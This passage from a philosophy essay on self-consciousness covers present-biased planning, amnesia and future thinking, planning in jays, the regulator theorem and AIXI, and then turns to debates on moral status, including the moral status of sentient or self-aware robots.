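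Knowing oneself can also make things worse. Suppose that, instead of the report, each of them has a coupon for one of the four films, which are now worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. Neil and Sophie count later rewards at half. Tess waits for the best film. Neil plans to do the same, but in week 3 he takes 8 that day over half of 13. Sophie knows that she too would take the 8 in week 3. In week 2 she would therefore take 5 that day over half of 8. So in week 1 she takes 3 that day over half of 5, and sees the worst film.

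| | Must miss one film | Can see one film |
|---|---|---|
| Tess (no bias) | Week 1, cost 3 | Week 4, reward 13 |
| Neil (biased, mispredicts himself) | Week 4, cost 13 | Week 3, reward 8 |
| Sophie (biased, predicts herself correctly) | Week 2, cost 5 | Week 1, reward 3 |

Neil does better here because he believes that he will wait, which gives him a reason to hold out for two weeks. Sophie has no such reason, because she knows that she would soon give in anyway. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that over a longer period even a tiny bias can seriously harm people like Neil when the costs are immediate, and people like Sophie when the rewards are immediate.

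Sophie's self-knowledge can even make her do unpleasant work too early. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, she has to write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday. The paper will be better if she has a whole day for it, and Saturday is the best time overall. But Sophie knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday and miss the football match she most wants to see, so she writes a worse paper on Friday night.

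Sophie lacks control over her later choices. If she could give the coupon to a friend and have him keep it until week 4, she would do so at once, because even at half weight the best film is worth 6.5 to her. Neil would see no need for this. Some people bind themselves, for example by checking into an alcohol clinic, which suggests they expect to be tempted. But people also repeatedly predict that they will have more willpower tomorrow, and O'Donoghue and Rabin think most people are a mixture of Neil and Sophie.

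A plan with several steps requires some assumption about which steps the planner will take later. The assumption needn't be accurate, since Neil has a plan every week despite his inaccurate assumptions. It also needn't be a thought about *oneself*. O'Donoghue and Rabin treat the person in each week as a separate agent, and if a flatmate would have the coupon in week 3, Sophie could predict the flatmate's choice in the same way as her own, though she might care less about which film the flatmate saw.

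### Imagining tomorrow

People often plan by imagining themselves in a future situation, such as standing in the queue at the airport. Endel Tulving thought this was closely related to remembering one's past, and psychologists now call both abilities *mental time travel*. Unlike Sophie's calculation, mental time travel seems to require representing oneself as oneself, because the person planning imagines that *she* will be in the queue.

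Tulving's main evidence was K.C., the patient with no episodic memory. When Tulving asked him what he would be doing the next day, K.C. paused for 15 seconds and said he didn't know. He described his state of mind as "Blank, I guess." *Contributions of Episodic Memory to Imagining the Future* recounts that such observations led Tulving to suggest that people must be able to remember past episodes to imagine future ones. According to *Eliminating episodic memory?*, later studies found similar problems in other people with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory.

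Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014), in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, dispute some writers' conclusion that people like K.C. are stuck in the present. K.C. knew that nobody can change the past, and said that he could change the future "by doing different things". He put ten of 15 events from his life in the right order, and four of the five he misplaced were events he didn't know about. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, he scored lower than almost everyone on living for present pleasure.

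In the most useful test, Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2011), in *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, measured how much K.C. valued future monetary rewards. He valued rewards less the later they came, and their value declined at a rate within the normal range. Craver and colleagues report this pattern for rewards of $100 and $2,000 with delays of up to ten years. If K.C. had been stuck in the present, he should have given future rewards very little value, and if he had had no sense of time, he should have preferred the larger reward however long the wait.

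Kwan (2015), in *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, found that other people with amnesia also valued future rewards normally. Healthy people are more willing to wait for a reward if something reminds them of an event in their own future. Most of Kwan's patients were too, although they struggled to imagine such events in any detail.

The evidence is mixed. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* describes a study in which healthy people became more patient when they imagined how they would spend a reward, but people with amnesia did not. *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* notes that rats with a damaged hippocampus become less willing to wait. H.C., one of the patients Craver and colleagues cite, may not be relevant, since Hurley, Maguire and Vargha-Khadem (2011), in *Patient HC with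 developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios*, found that she imagined the future about as well as anyone else.

K.C.'s case is still good evidence that someone can care about the future without being able to picture himself in it, but it is weaker evidence about planning. In the money test, he only had to choose between options that someone else had set out, whereas a planner has to come up with the options and put the steps in order. He was also still self-conscious in other ways, so he may well have thought of the later reward as *his*.

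### Breakfast for jays

Birds that store food are another test of whether planning requires mental time travel. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can act on a need they do not have yet. In 2007 Caroline Raby and her colleagues tested this with California scrub-jays. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiments.

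Each morning for six days, a jay spent two hours in one of two compartments. One always contained food then and the other never did. On the sixth evening, the jay got food it could store, and for the first time it could store it in either compartment. The jays stored more in the compartment where they had gone hungry, about three times as much according to National Geographic's *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future*. In a second experiment, each compartment offered a different food in the mornings, and the jays tended to store in each one the food it had lacked.

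The jays had only one chance to store food in each experiment, so they could not have learned from earlier results that storing it in a particular place helped them. But the psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested a simpler explanation: jays tend to store food where they have not found that kind of food before. This would help even a bird that did not think about the future, because a thief that raided one place would not get all the food.

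Amodio and colleagues tried to test the two explanations against each other with Eurasian jays. Over nine days, each bird visited three compartments in a repeating order while food appeared on a different cycle. A bird planning ahead should have stored food in different places from one just spreading it around. Neither explanation fitted well. In the second of two experiments, they estimated a probability of 0.72 that the birds had no preference between compartments, compared with 0.16 for Shettleworth's explanation and 0.002 for planning.

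This is not strong evidence against Raby's conclusion, because only six birds completed the second experiment, they belonged to a different species, and the pattern they had to learn was much more complicated. But it means nobody has yet ruled out Shettleworth's explanation of what the scrub-jays did.

Even if the scrub-jays were planning, they may not have represented themselves as themselves. A jay might anticipate that there will be hunger in the left-hand compartment tomorrow, and store food there, without representing *whose* hunger it will be. It doesn't need to represent this as long as it plans only for itself.

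First-person thought seems to become necessary when someone has to recognise himself in information that could have been about anyone. For example, a man with a flight to catch also makes plans for other people and can learn about his own journey from a passenger list, so he has to represent himself in his planning.

### The regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." If a planner regulates a world that contains the planner, the title may seem to imply that a good planner must have a model of itself.

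Suppose a controller keeps a greenhouse at a steady temperature. The weather may be cold, mild or hot, and the controller can heat, do nothing or run a fan. The weather and the controller's response together determine the temperature inside. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as good if it makes the *entropy* of the outcomes as low as possible, which means roughly that it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Their proof goes like this:

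1. Suppose that in cold weather the controller sometimes gives a response that leads to 20 degrees and sometimes one that leads to 15, and that 20 degrees is at least as common overall.
2. It could make the temperature more predictable by always giving the response that leads to 20 degrees when the weather is cold.
3. So if a controller is as good as possible, all the responses it gives in the same weather lead to the same temperature.
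4. If it still varies its response in the same weather, it is more complicated than it needs to be.
5. So the simplest of the best controllers always responds to the same weather in the same way.

Conant and Ashby call such a controller a model of the weather because its responses depend on the weather in a fixed way. This is a very weak sense of "model". A list with the entries "cold: heat", "mild: do nothing" and "hot: fan" is enough, and the controller doesn't have to predict anything. If heating were the best response in all weather, a heater that was always on would count as a model too. The theorem also doesn't require the outcome to be desirable, so a controller that reliably held the temperature at 60 degrees and killed the plants would satisfy it.

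The argument that a planner must model itself fails for the same reason. If the system includes the robot's legs, the theorem implies that the simplest optimal controller would give a fixed response to each state of the legs, but not that it has an internal picture of them, let alone represents them as its own. The robot needed a model of its body because it had to discover what would work after the damage, whereas in Conant and Ashby's setting somebody could work out the right responses in advance.

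### A planner outside its world

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a counterexample to the claim that any planner must represent itself. It is a mathematical definition of an ideal planner that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. At each step it does the following:

1. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards in response to its actions.
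2. It discards the programs that don't fit what has happened so far, and gives more weight to shorter ones. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits.
3. It calculates which action would lead to the greatest expected total reward up to some final date, on the assumption that it will also choose the best action at every later step.
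4. It takes that action, observes the result and starts again.

No real computer could carry out these steps, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method for finding out what they all do. This also means that none of the programs AIXI considers could contain AIXI. In its calculations, its actions come from outside the world. AIXI can learn how a robot arm responds to its commands, but it treats the arm as part of the environment. It still plans in the sense that it chooses actions for their expected consequences, and by definition no agent with the same starting assumptions could do this better.

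AIXI isn't a counterexample to every claim about self-models, because the third step includes an assumption about AIXI's own future choices. In the simplest version of AIXI, the assumption is correct, because later rewards count as much as earlier ones and the final date never changes. In this respect AIXI is like Tess. If it had a present bias and made the same assumption, it would make Neil's mistake.

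AIXI also illustrates what can go wrong if a real planner doesn't know that it is part of the world. Imagine a computer that runs an approximation of AIXI and controls a crane holding an anvil. It might learn from minor accidents that low rewards tend to follow falling objects. But nothing in its calculations identifies any object in the world as the computer running them, so it could drop the anvil on its own circuits without foreseeing that this would end its planning. AIXI shows that a planner without a self-model is possible in theory, but it doesn't show that a real planner could safely do without one.

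Its designers could mark the computer on a map as something to protect, much as Robbie's map has an object labelled "R". That would usually be enough. But suppose there are two identical computers in the room, each with its own crane, and the map doesn't show which one is doing the planning. The planner would be in the same position as Lewis's gods. It could send a command and see which crane moved, but it would have to infer from the result which computer *it* was. That inference looks very much like a first-person thought, though Cappelen and Dever would probably say the planner only needs a better-connected label.

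### Predicting a choice while making it

Sophie predicts in week 1 what she will do in week 3. Whether she can still predict her choice while she is making it is more controversial. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that she can't, because "deliberation crowds out prediction". On his view, someone who is choosing between options cannot also assign probabilities to them. Alan Hájek replied in 2016 that she can, and that it is rational to do so.

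One argument for Levi's view, which Wolfgang Spohn also gave in a similar form, is about bets. If Sophie thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she will see the film, she should be willing to pay up to $4 for a ticket that pays $10 if she does. But if she is nearly undecided and someone offers her the ticket for $6, she can buy it, see the film and make $4. So the price she will pay doesn't reveal how likely she thought she was to go. Levi and Spohn infer that she had no such probability. Hájek rejects this kind of argument, and he seems right to. The offer changes what Sophie has reason to do, so it is a bad way to measure what she expected before she heard it, but she could still have had a probability then.

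Levi's other main argument goes roughly like this:

1. Sophie can deliberate about an option only if it is open to her, meaning that nothing she is certain of rules it out.
2. Suppose she is certain that she will choose rationally, and she works out that it would be irrational to see the film.
3. She is then certain that she won't see it, so seeing it is no longer open to her.
4. So only rational options are ever open to her, and the principles of rational choice have nothing left to rule out.

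This argument depends on Sophie being certain that she will choose rationally, and people rarely are. If she is only 95 per cent sure, the film is still an option. Even if she were certain, she would first have had to use the principles to compare the options and find out which was rational.

Predicting a choice while making it is odd, but Sophie can do it without treating the prediction as her decision. If she reasons "I'll probably go, so I'll go", she treats her choice as something that will happen to her, as Moran says the gambler does when he relies on his record instead of deciding. On Korsgaard's view, too, Sophie still has to decide whether to act on her desire to see the film. But a friend who knows her habits could be fairly confident that she will go, and Sophie has at least as much evidence as the friend. If she knows that she has given in on the last ten Saturdays and believes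 this makes it likely that she will give in again, it would be strange if she had to drop that belief as soon as she began to deliberate.

Her prediction may be unstable, because she can change her mind in response to it. Noticing that she is about to give in might annoy her so much that she stays at home. Some people might do the opposite of whatever they predicted, so they could not make such predictions accurately. But most people aren't so contrary, and for them a prediction can be a useful warning.

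Planning is possible even if Levi is right. In week 1, Sophie has to predict what she will do in weeks 2 and 3, but she isn't choosing between those options yet. O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that she can't decide in advance what she will do then. Real people are often less sure which of their later choices they can settle now. A man who sets his alarm for five may believe that he has already decided to get up, but if he has slept through it every day this week, he should probably ask someone to phone him.

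## Self-consciousness and moral status

Self-consciousness may affect how others ought to treat a being, as well as what the being can do. Locke, in *Of Identity and Diversity*, defined a person as a thinking being that has reason and "can consider itself as itself, the same thinking thing, in different times and places". Philosophers have since used similar definitions to defend three claims:

- Only self-conscious beings have moral status, meaning that they matter morally for their own sake.
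- Killing a self-conscious being is more seriously wrong than killing one that is not self-conscious.
- Only self-conscious beings are responsible for what they do.

Someone can accept one of these claims without the others. For example, nobody holds a newborn responsible for anything, but nearly everyone thinks that hurting her wrongs her.

### Responsibility

Locke was mainly interested in responsibility. He called "person" a forensic term, used to assign actions and their merit to someone, and he thought people are accountable only for actions they are conscious of having done. If a prince's soul, carrying the prince's memories, entered a cobbler's body, everyone else would take the resulting person for the cobbler, but that person would be accountable only for what the prince had done.

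Locke's account makes responsibility depend too much on memory. He knew that courts punish people for what they did while drunk, even if they remember nothing. He explained that courts do this because they cannot check whether someone has really forgotten, and suggested that God, who can, might not hold people to account for actions they have forgotten. But most people would still blame a drunk driver who had truly forgotten the crash. It seems to be enough that he knew what he was doing when he decided to drink and drive, whether or not he knew his motives.

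### Tooley on the right to life

The best-known argument that killing is worse if the victim is self-conscious comes from Tooley (1972), in *Abortion and Infanticide*. It goes roughly like this:

1. A being has a right to something only if it is capable of wanting it. If a man asks a friend to destroy something he owns, she does not violate his rights by doing so, which suggests that rights protect what people want.
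2. The right to life is a right to continue existing as a subject of experiences. Someone who reprogrammed a man's brain and replaced all his memories, beliefs and character traits would violate this right, even though his body would survive.
3. A being can want something to be true only if it has the concepts needed to understand it.
4. So a being can want to continue existing as a subject only if it has the concept of a continuing subject and believes that it is one itself.
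5. So only a being that is aware of itself in this way has a right to life.

The fourth step requires a first-person thought. Believing that some continuing subject exists would not be enough, just as it was not enough for Oedipus to believe that somebody had killed Laius.

Tooley thinks his conclusion explains a common judgment about kittens. Most people think it is worse to kill an adult human than to torture him for an hour, but much worse to torture a newborn kitten for an hour than to kill it. On his account, the kitten can want a pain to stop without any idea of itself, but it cannot want to continue existing.

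This explanation exposes a weakness in the argument. According to the third step, the kitten can want its pain to stop only if it has some concept of pain, and Tooley accepts this. But we can be much more certain that torturing a newborn kitten wrongs it than that the kitten has concepts. If a being doesn't need a concept of suffering to have a claim not to suffer, it might not need a concept of itself to have a claim to go on living.

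### Singer on replaceability

Peter Singer also counts only rational, self-conscious beings as persons, but his argument in *Practical Ethics* (1979) is mostly about the consequences of killing, not about rights. Persons can want things for their own future, and killing them frustrates those desires. A being that is sentient but not self-conscious has no such desires, so its death mainly prevents the pleasure it would have had. Singer calls merely sentient beings *replaceable* because he thinks another being's pleasure can make up for this loss.

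Suppose a farmer painlessly kills a hen that has had a good life and replaces her with another, which would not otherwise have existed and will live just as well. If hens are not self-conscious, Singer's argument implies that this killing makes the world no worse. The argument would not justify most actual farming, since many farmed animals don't have good lives.

It is not obvious why the same argument doesn't apply to people. If someone killed a woman and created another whose desires would all be satisfied, the total might be just as good. Singer answers that satisfying a newly created desire does not make up for frustrating an existing one. This is plausible, but then it is unclear why a new hen's pleasures should make up for those the old hen loses. Tom Regan objected more generally that the argument treats animals as mere containers for pleasure, when it is the hen herself that matters.

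### McMahan on the interest in surviving

Tooley and Singer both draw a line between persons and other beings, although self-consciousness seems to develop gradually. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan treats a being's interest in surviving as a matter of degree. Its strength depends on how good the being's future would be and how closely its present mind is connected to its future mind by things like memories and intentions.

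Suppose death would deprive a newborn of 80 good years and a 30-year-old woman of 50. The newborn will remember nothing of her present life and has no plans, so perhaps her future should count at only 5 per cent of its full value. If the woman's future counts at 80 per cent, the newborn loses the equivalent of 4 years and the woman loses 40. The figures are invented to show how a being can have a weak interest in surviving even with a long and happy life ahead.

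If this interest alone determined how wrong a killing was, it would be much less wrong to kill an 80-year-old than a 30-year-old. McMahan therefore says that killing any person is equally wrong, because it violates the respect owed to persons, and that the wrongness varies with the strength of the interest only for other beings. This avoids the conclusion about old people, but it brings back a sharp line between persons and other beings. A child becomes self-conscious over several years, and it is hard to see why the wrongness of killing her should stop depending on the strength of her interest at some point during those years.

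The account also treats killing and injury very differently. McMahan, in *Infanticide*, says the reason not to damage a fetus comes from the interests of the person it will become. Similarly, someone who injures a newborn in a way that will cause her pain at 30 wrongs the adult she will become. If he kills her instead, that adult never exists. So the account seems to imply that injuring a newborn can be worse than killing her, which is hard to believe.

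### DeGrazia on different interests

DeGrazia argues that each of his four types of self-awareness gives a being different interests. An animal that is aware that its body is its own and that it can act has an interest in pursuing its aims. An animal that is aware of its place among others has an interest in their company. He therefore thinks it is wrong to separate infant monkeys from their mothers in experiments, and wrong to keep dogs or monkeys in separate cages without an exceptionally good reason, such as a dangerous infection. Introspective awareness matters less directly. Animals have an interest in keeping it because it helps them achieve their goals and get on with others.

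Narrative identity, the awareness of one's life as something like a story, gives a being a very strong interest in staying alive. Death would stop it from completing the projects that give its life meaning, such as raising a family or composing music. DeGrazia calls this perhaps the strongest ground for a right to life.

Galen Strawson denies that he experiences his life as a story, and it would be absurd to think that this makes killing him less wrong. This need not count against DeGrazia's definition, which requires only most of the features it lists. Strawson has memories, relationships and plans whether or not he calls them a story. Plans and relationships probably make death such a great loss, and seeing one's life as a story may add little.

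### Newborns

Tooley accepts that his argument denies newborns a right to life. He proposed permitting infanticide during a short period after birth, such as a week, until psychologists found out when children acquire the concept of a continuing self. Singer reaches a similar conclusion, though he has mainly defended infanticide in cases of severe disability. Most people find such conclusions unacceptable. DeGrazia's view has a similar difficulty, because a two-year-old probably has no narrative identity yet and so would lack what DeGrazia considers the strongest ground for a right to life.

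The most natural reply is that a newborn *will* become self-conscious if nobody kills her. Tooley answers with an imaginary chemical that would give a growing kitten a mind like a human adult's:

1. It would not be seriously wrong to kill a newborn kitten instead of injecting it with the chemical.
2. Stopping a process is no worse than deciding not to start it, if the motive is the same, both take little effort and nothing else is at stake.
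3. So if a kitten received the injection by accident, it would not be seriously wrong to kill it before its new mind developed.
4. The injected kitten has the same potential as a human baby, so this potential cannot be what makes it seriously wrong to kill a baby.

Many people would reject the second step because they think killing someone is worse than failing to save them. Tooley replies that killing seems worse because killers usually have worse motives. If Jones sees that a bomb is about to kill Smith, and keeps quiet because he wants Smith dead, Jones seems no better than if he had shot Smith. The example is convincing, but Smith already has a right to life, so it doesn't show that destroying a being with a human future is no worse than declining to give a being such a future.

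McMahan accepts that an infant's potential can give her an interest in her future, but denies that it raises her moral status. He imagines discovering that dogs could become as intelligent as five-year-old children if they were trained intensively every day for their first five years. He thinks people would give a higher status only to the dogs that had developed this intelligence. Children also need years of care and conversation to develop their minds, which weakens the objection that their development is natural and the dogs' would not be.

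Newborns may have protections that do not depend on their minds. Warren argues in *The Moral Significance of Birth* that an infant's biological and social relationships make killing her morally different from even a relatively late abortion. This explains why a society might protect all infants equally, but not how bad death is for the infant herself.

### Sleepers and people with dementia

A sleeping woman has no conscious desire to live, but she still has the concept of herself as a continuing subject. Tooley therefore says that killing someone violates their right to life if they would want to live were they not asleep, emotionally disturbed or indoctrinated. This seems right, and it also covers a man whose temporary depression makes him say he wishes he were dead.

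Tooley's account does not cover every temporary loss of self-consciousness. A letter to The New York Review of Books objected to Jonathan Glover's similar view by pointing out that some stroke patients remain awake but lose the neural capacity for self-awareness for several months. Surely they do not lose their right to life. A defender of Tooley could say that these patients keep this right because they will recover, but then a newborn's future self-consciousness should arguably count too. The defender could instead say that they keep it because they used to want to live, but then people with advanced dementia may also keep it, even if they will never recover.

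McMahan's theory allows for this second answer. According to a review of *The Ethics of Killing*, people who used to be persons may still be owed the respect owed to persons. The idea is attractive, but it explains why killing them is wrong by what they used to be, while the rest of his theory is about what a being is like at the time of death.

DeGrazia's approach identifies what matters to the patient now. A woman with dementia may no longer remember her life story but still enjoy company, want to walk in the garden and suffer when she is alone. These are reasons to care for her well, but they do not settle whether doctors should follow her earlier instructions about prolonging her life.

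Hershenov (2016) rejects the starting point of all these accounts. He argues that even human beings without minds have an interest in healthy development, and that humans have a higher moral status than other living things because they can lose so much. On his view, everyone with dementia has moral protection, whatever they are aware of. But a plant can also be healthy or unhealthy, and if a plant has no interests, it is unclear how a human without a mind could have them.

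### Great apes

If self-consciousness makes killing worse, killing some animals may be much worse than people usually assume. Tooley suspected that people who kill adult animals might be "murdering innocent persons". Singer argues that great apes are persons, and DeGrazia thinks some of them may have narrative identities. His best candidates are apes that humans taught to use language. Kanzi, a bonobo, could distinguish "Pour the coke into the milk" from "Pour the milk into the coke". Koko, a gorilla, reportedly signed "old gorilla" when someone asked what had happened on her birthday, and later expressed regret for biting a companion. The anecdotes about Koko depend heavily on how her human companions interpreted her signs, so they are weak evidence that she saw her life as a story.

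McMahan points out that most people would accept killing a chimpanzee if a three-year-old needed its organs. They usually explain this by saying that chimpanzees lack capacities such as self-consciousness and autonomy. But a human fetus late in pregnancy also lacks these capacities, and most people would not accept killing one for its organs.

People could answer that the fetus is human. McMahan replies with an imaginary series of animals. The first is an ordinary chimpanzee, and each later one has one more human gene in place of a chimpanzee gene, until the last is fully human. It would be strange if an animal's moral status depended on how many human genes it had, regardless of what it could think or feel.

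McMahan's view has its own unwelcome implication for people born with such severe cognitive disabilities that their minds will never have more unity over time than an animal's. He concludes that, apart from the effects on others, killing them is no worse than killing an animal with similar capacities. *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive Disability Ethics and Policies* describes his long dispute with Eva Feder Kittay, who argues from a relational view of humanity that these people have full human worth. Relationships clearly give parents and carers special duties, but it is less clear that they explain why strangers owe more to such a person than to a chimpanzee that has close relationships of its own.

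### Whether sentience is enough

In *Robots with Moral Status?*, DeGrazia (2022) concludes that every sentient being has moral status, because it has experiences that can go well or badly from its own point of view. Kant, by contrast, thought that only rational beings matter for their own sake, and that cruelty to animals is wrong mainly because it makes people crueller to each other. DeGrazia's counterexample is tormenting a cat for fun. The harm to the cat is enough to make this wrong, whatever the effect on the tormentor's character.

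If DeGrazia is right that a newborn can feel pain without being aware that *she* is in pain, her pain already gives others a reason to stop it. Self-consciousness could make pain worse, since an adult may dread more of it or worry about what it means. But it can also make pain easier to bear. A man at the dentist, unlike an animal at the vet, knows why he is in pain and that it will soon stop. So there is no general reason to think that pain matters more when the one feeling it is aware of it as their own.

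On Rosenthal's higher-order theory, sentience requires a kind of self-representation, so only beings that represent themselves would have moral status. But their pain would still matter because of how it felt, and self-representation would matter only because they could not feel pain without it.

Self-consciousness could then affect only *which* interests a being has. A woman with a career to plan would have more to lose than a hen, but if they suffered equally, their suffering would count equally. DeGrazia is sympathetic to a stronger view, which he admits is controversial, that persons also have a right not to have their most important interests sacrificed for the common good. An interest in completing a life's work explains why death can be a greater loss for a person than for a hen, but it doesn't obviously explain why it would be wrong to sacrifice one person to save five if it is permissible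 to sacrifice one hen to save five hens.

### Self-consciousness without feeling

Now imagine a robot that knows what it is, remembers its past and plans its future. It has conscious experiences, but none of them feels good or bad. DeGrazia argues that such a robot would have no moral status:

1. A being has moral status only if others have obligations to treat it in certain ways for its own sake.
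2. Nobody can act for the sake of a being that has no interests.
3. A being that finds nothing pleasant or unpleasant does not care what happens to it, so it has no interests. A car needs oil to run well, but it has no interest in getting any.
4. So a being without sentience has no moral status, however well it knows itself.

The third step is the most doubtful. Frances Kamm suggested to DeGrazia that there could be angel-like beings that felt nothing pleasant or unpleasant but still had values and preferred to act on them. Stopping them would seem to set back their interests. DeGrazia replies that if they really care about their aims, they will feel frustrated when they fail, so they are sentient. If they feel nothing, they can't be hurt, and he thinks the point of moral status is to protect vulnerable beings. He is not certain, and says that anyone who disagrees can amend his view so that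 a conscious being needs either sentience or values.

The amended view seems better. David Chalmers imagines Vulcans, conscious beings named after the *Star Trek* characters, who have goals and rich intellectual lives but no pleasure or suffering. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one just to save an hour on the way to work. A Vulcan who had spent ten years on a proof would lose something by dying before she finished it, even if she would not feel frustrated. DeGrazia could object that people who imagine her devotion to the proof cannot help imagining that she minds whether she finishes. This makes the example less reliable, but it does not show that having a goal requires feelings.

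The moral status of a robot with no experiences is harder to defend. DeGrazia would say that it had a self-model but no awareness of itself. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and their colleagues leave open whether sophisticated agency could be enough for moral status without consciousness. They argue that AI companies should prepare for the possibility that some systems will soon matter morally, because they are conscious or because they are sophisticated agents. But if there is nothing it is like to be the robot, it is hard to say how anything could be good or bad *for it*, except in the sense that oil is good for a car.

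Locke would not have counted either robot as a person. His definition mentions only thought and self-consciousness, but he adds that persons must be capable of happiness and misery. He also thought that concern for one's own happiness unavoidably accompanies consciousness, so he may not have believed that a being could be conscious of itself and feel nothing.

DeGrazia thinks that if a robot turned out to be sentient, people would have to avoid making it suffer, as they should with animals. If it also had a narrative identity, it would have rights that usually prevented people from using it against its interests. And if it could make decisions based on its own values, it would be entitled to refuse to take part in research. Companies want robots that can do more and more of people's work, which DeGrazia warns could lead them to create and then enslave beings with interests of their own.

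Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner propose testing whether a machine is conscious by asking it about ideas that seem to require familiarity with experience, such as leaving one's body or surviving death. They would limit what it could learn about these ideas beforehand, so that it could not just repeat what people say. DeGrazia thinks that once we had good evidence that a robot was conscious, it would be fairly easy to tell whether it had feelings.

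This is too optimistic for language models, because a model that described its distress convincingly might only be imitating people, as Gemini probably was when it described writing its elephant poem. A model's accurate report of its internal states would be better evidence of self-knowledge, but would not show that any of those states felt good or bad. Failing Schneider and Turner's test would show even less about whether a system has feelings, because newborns and cats would fail it too.
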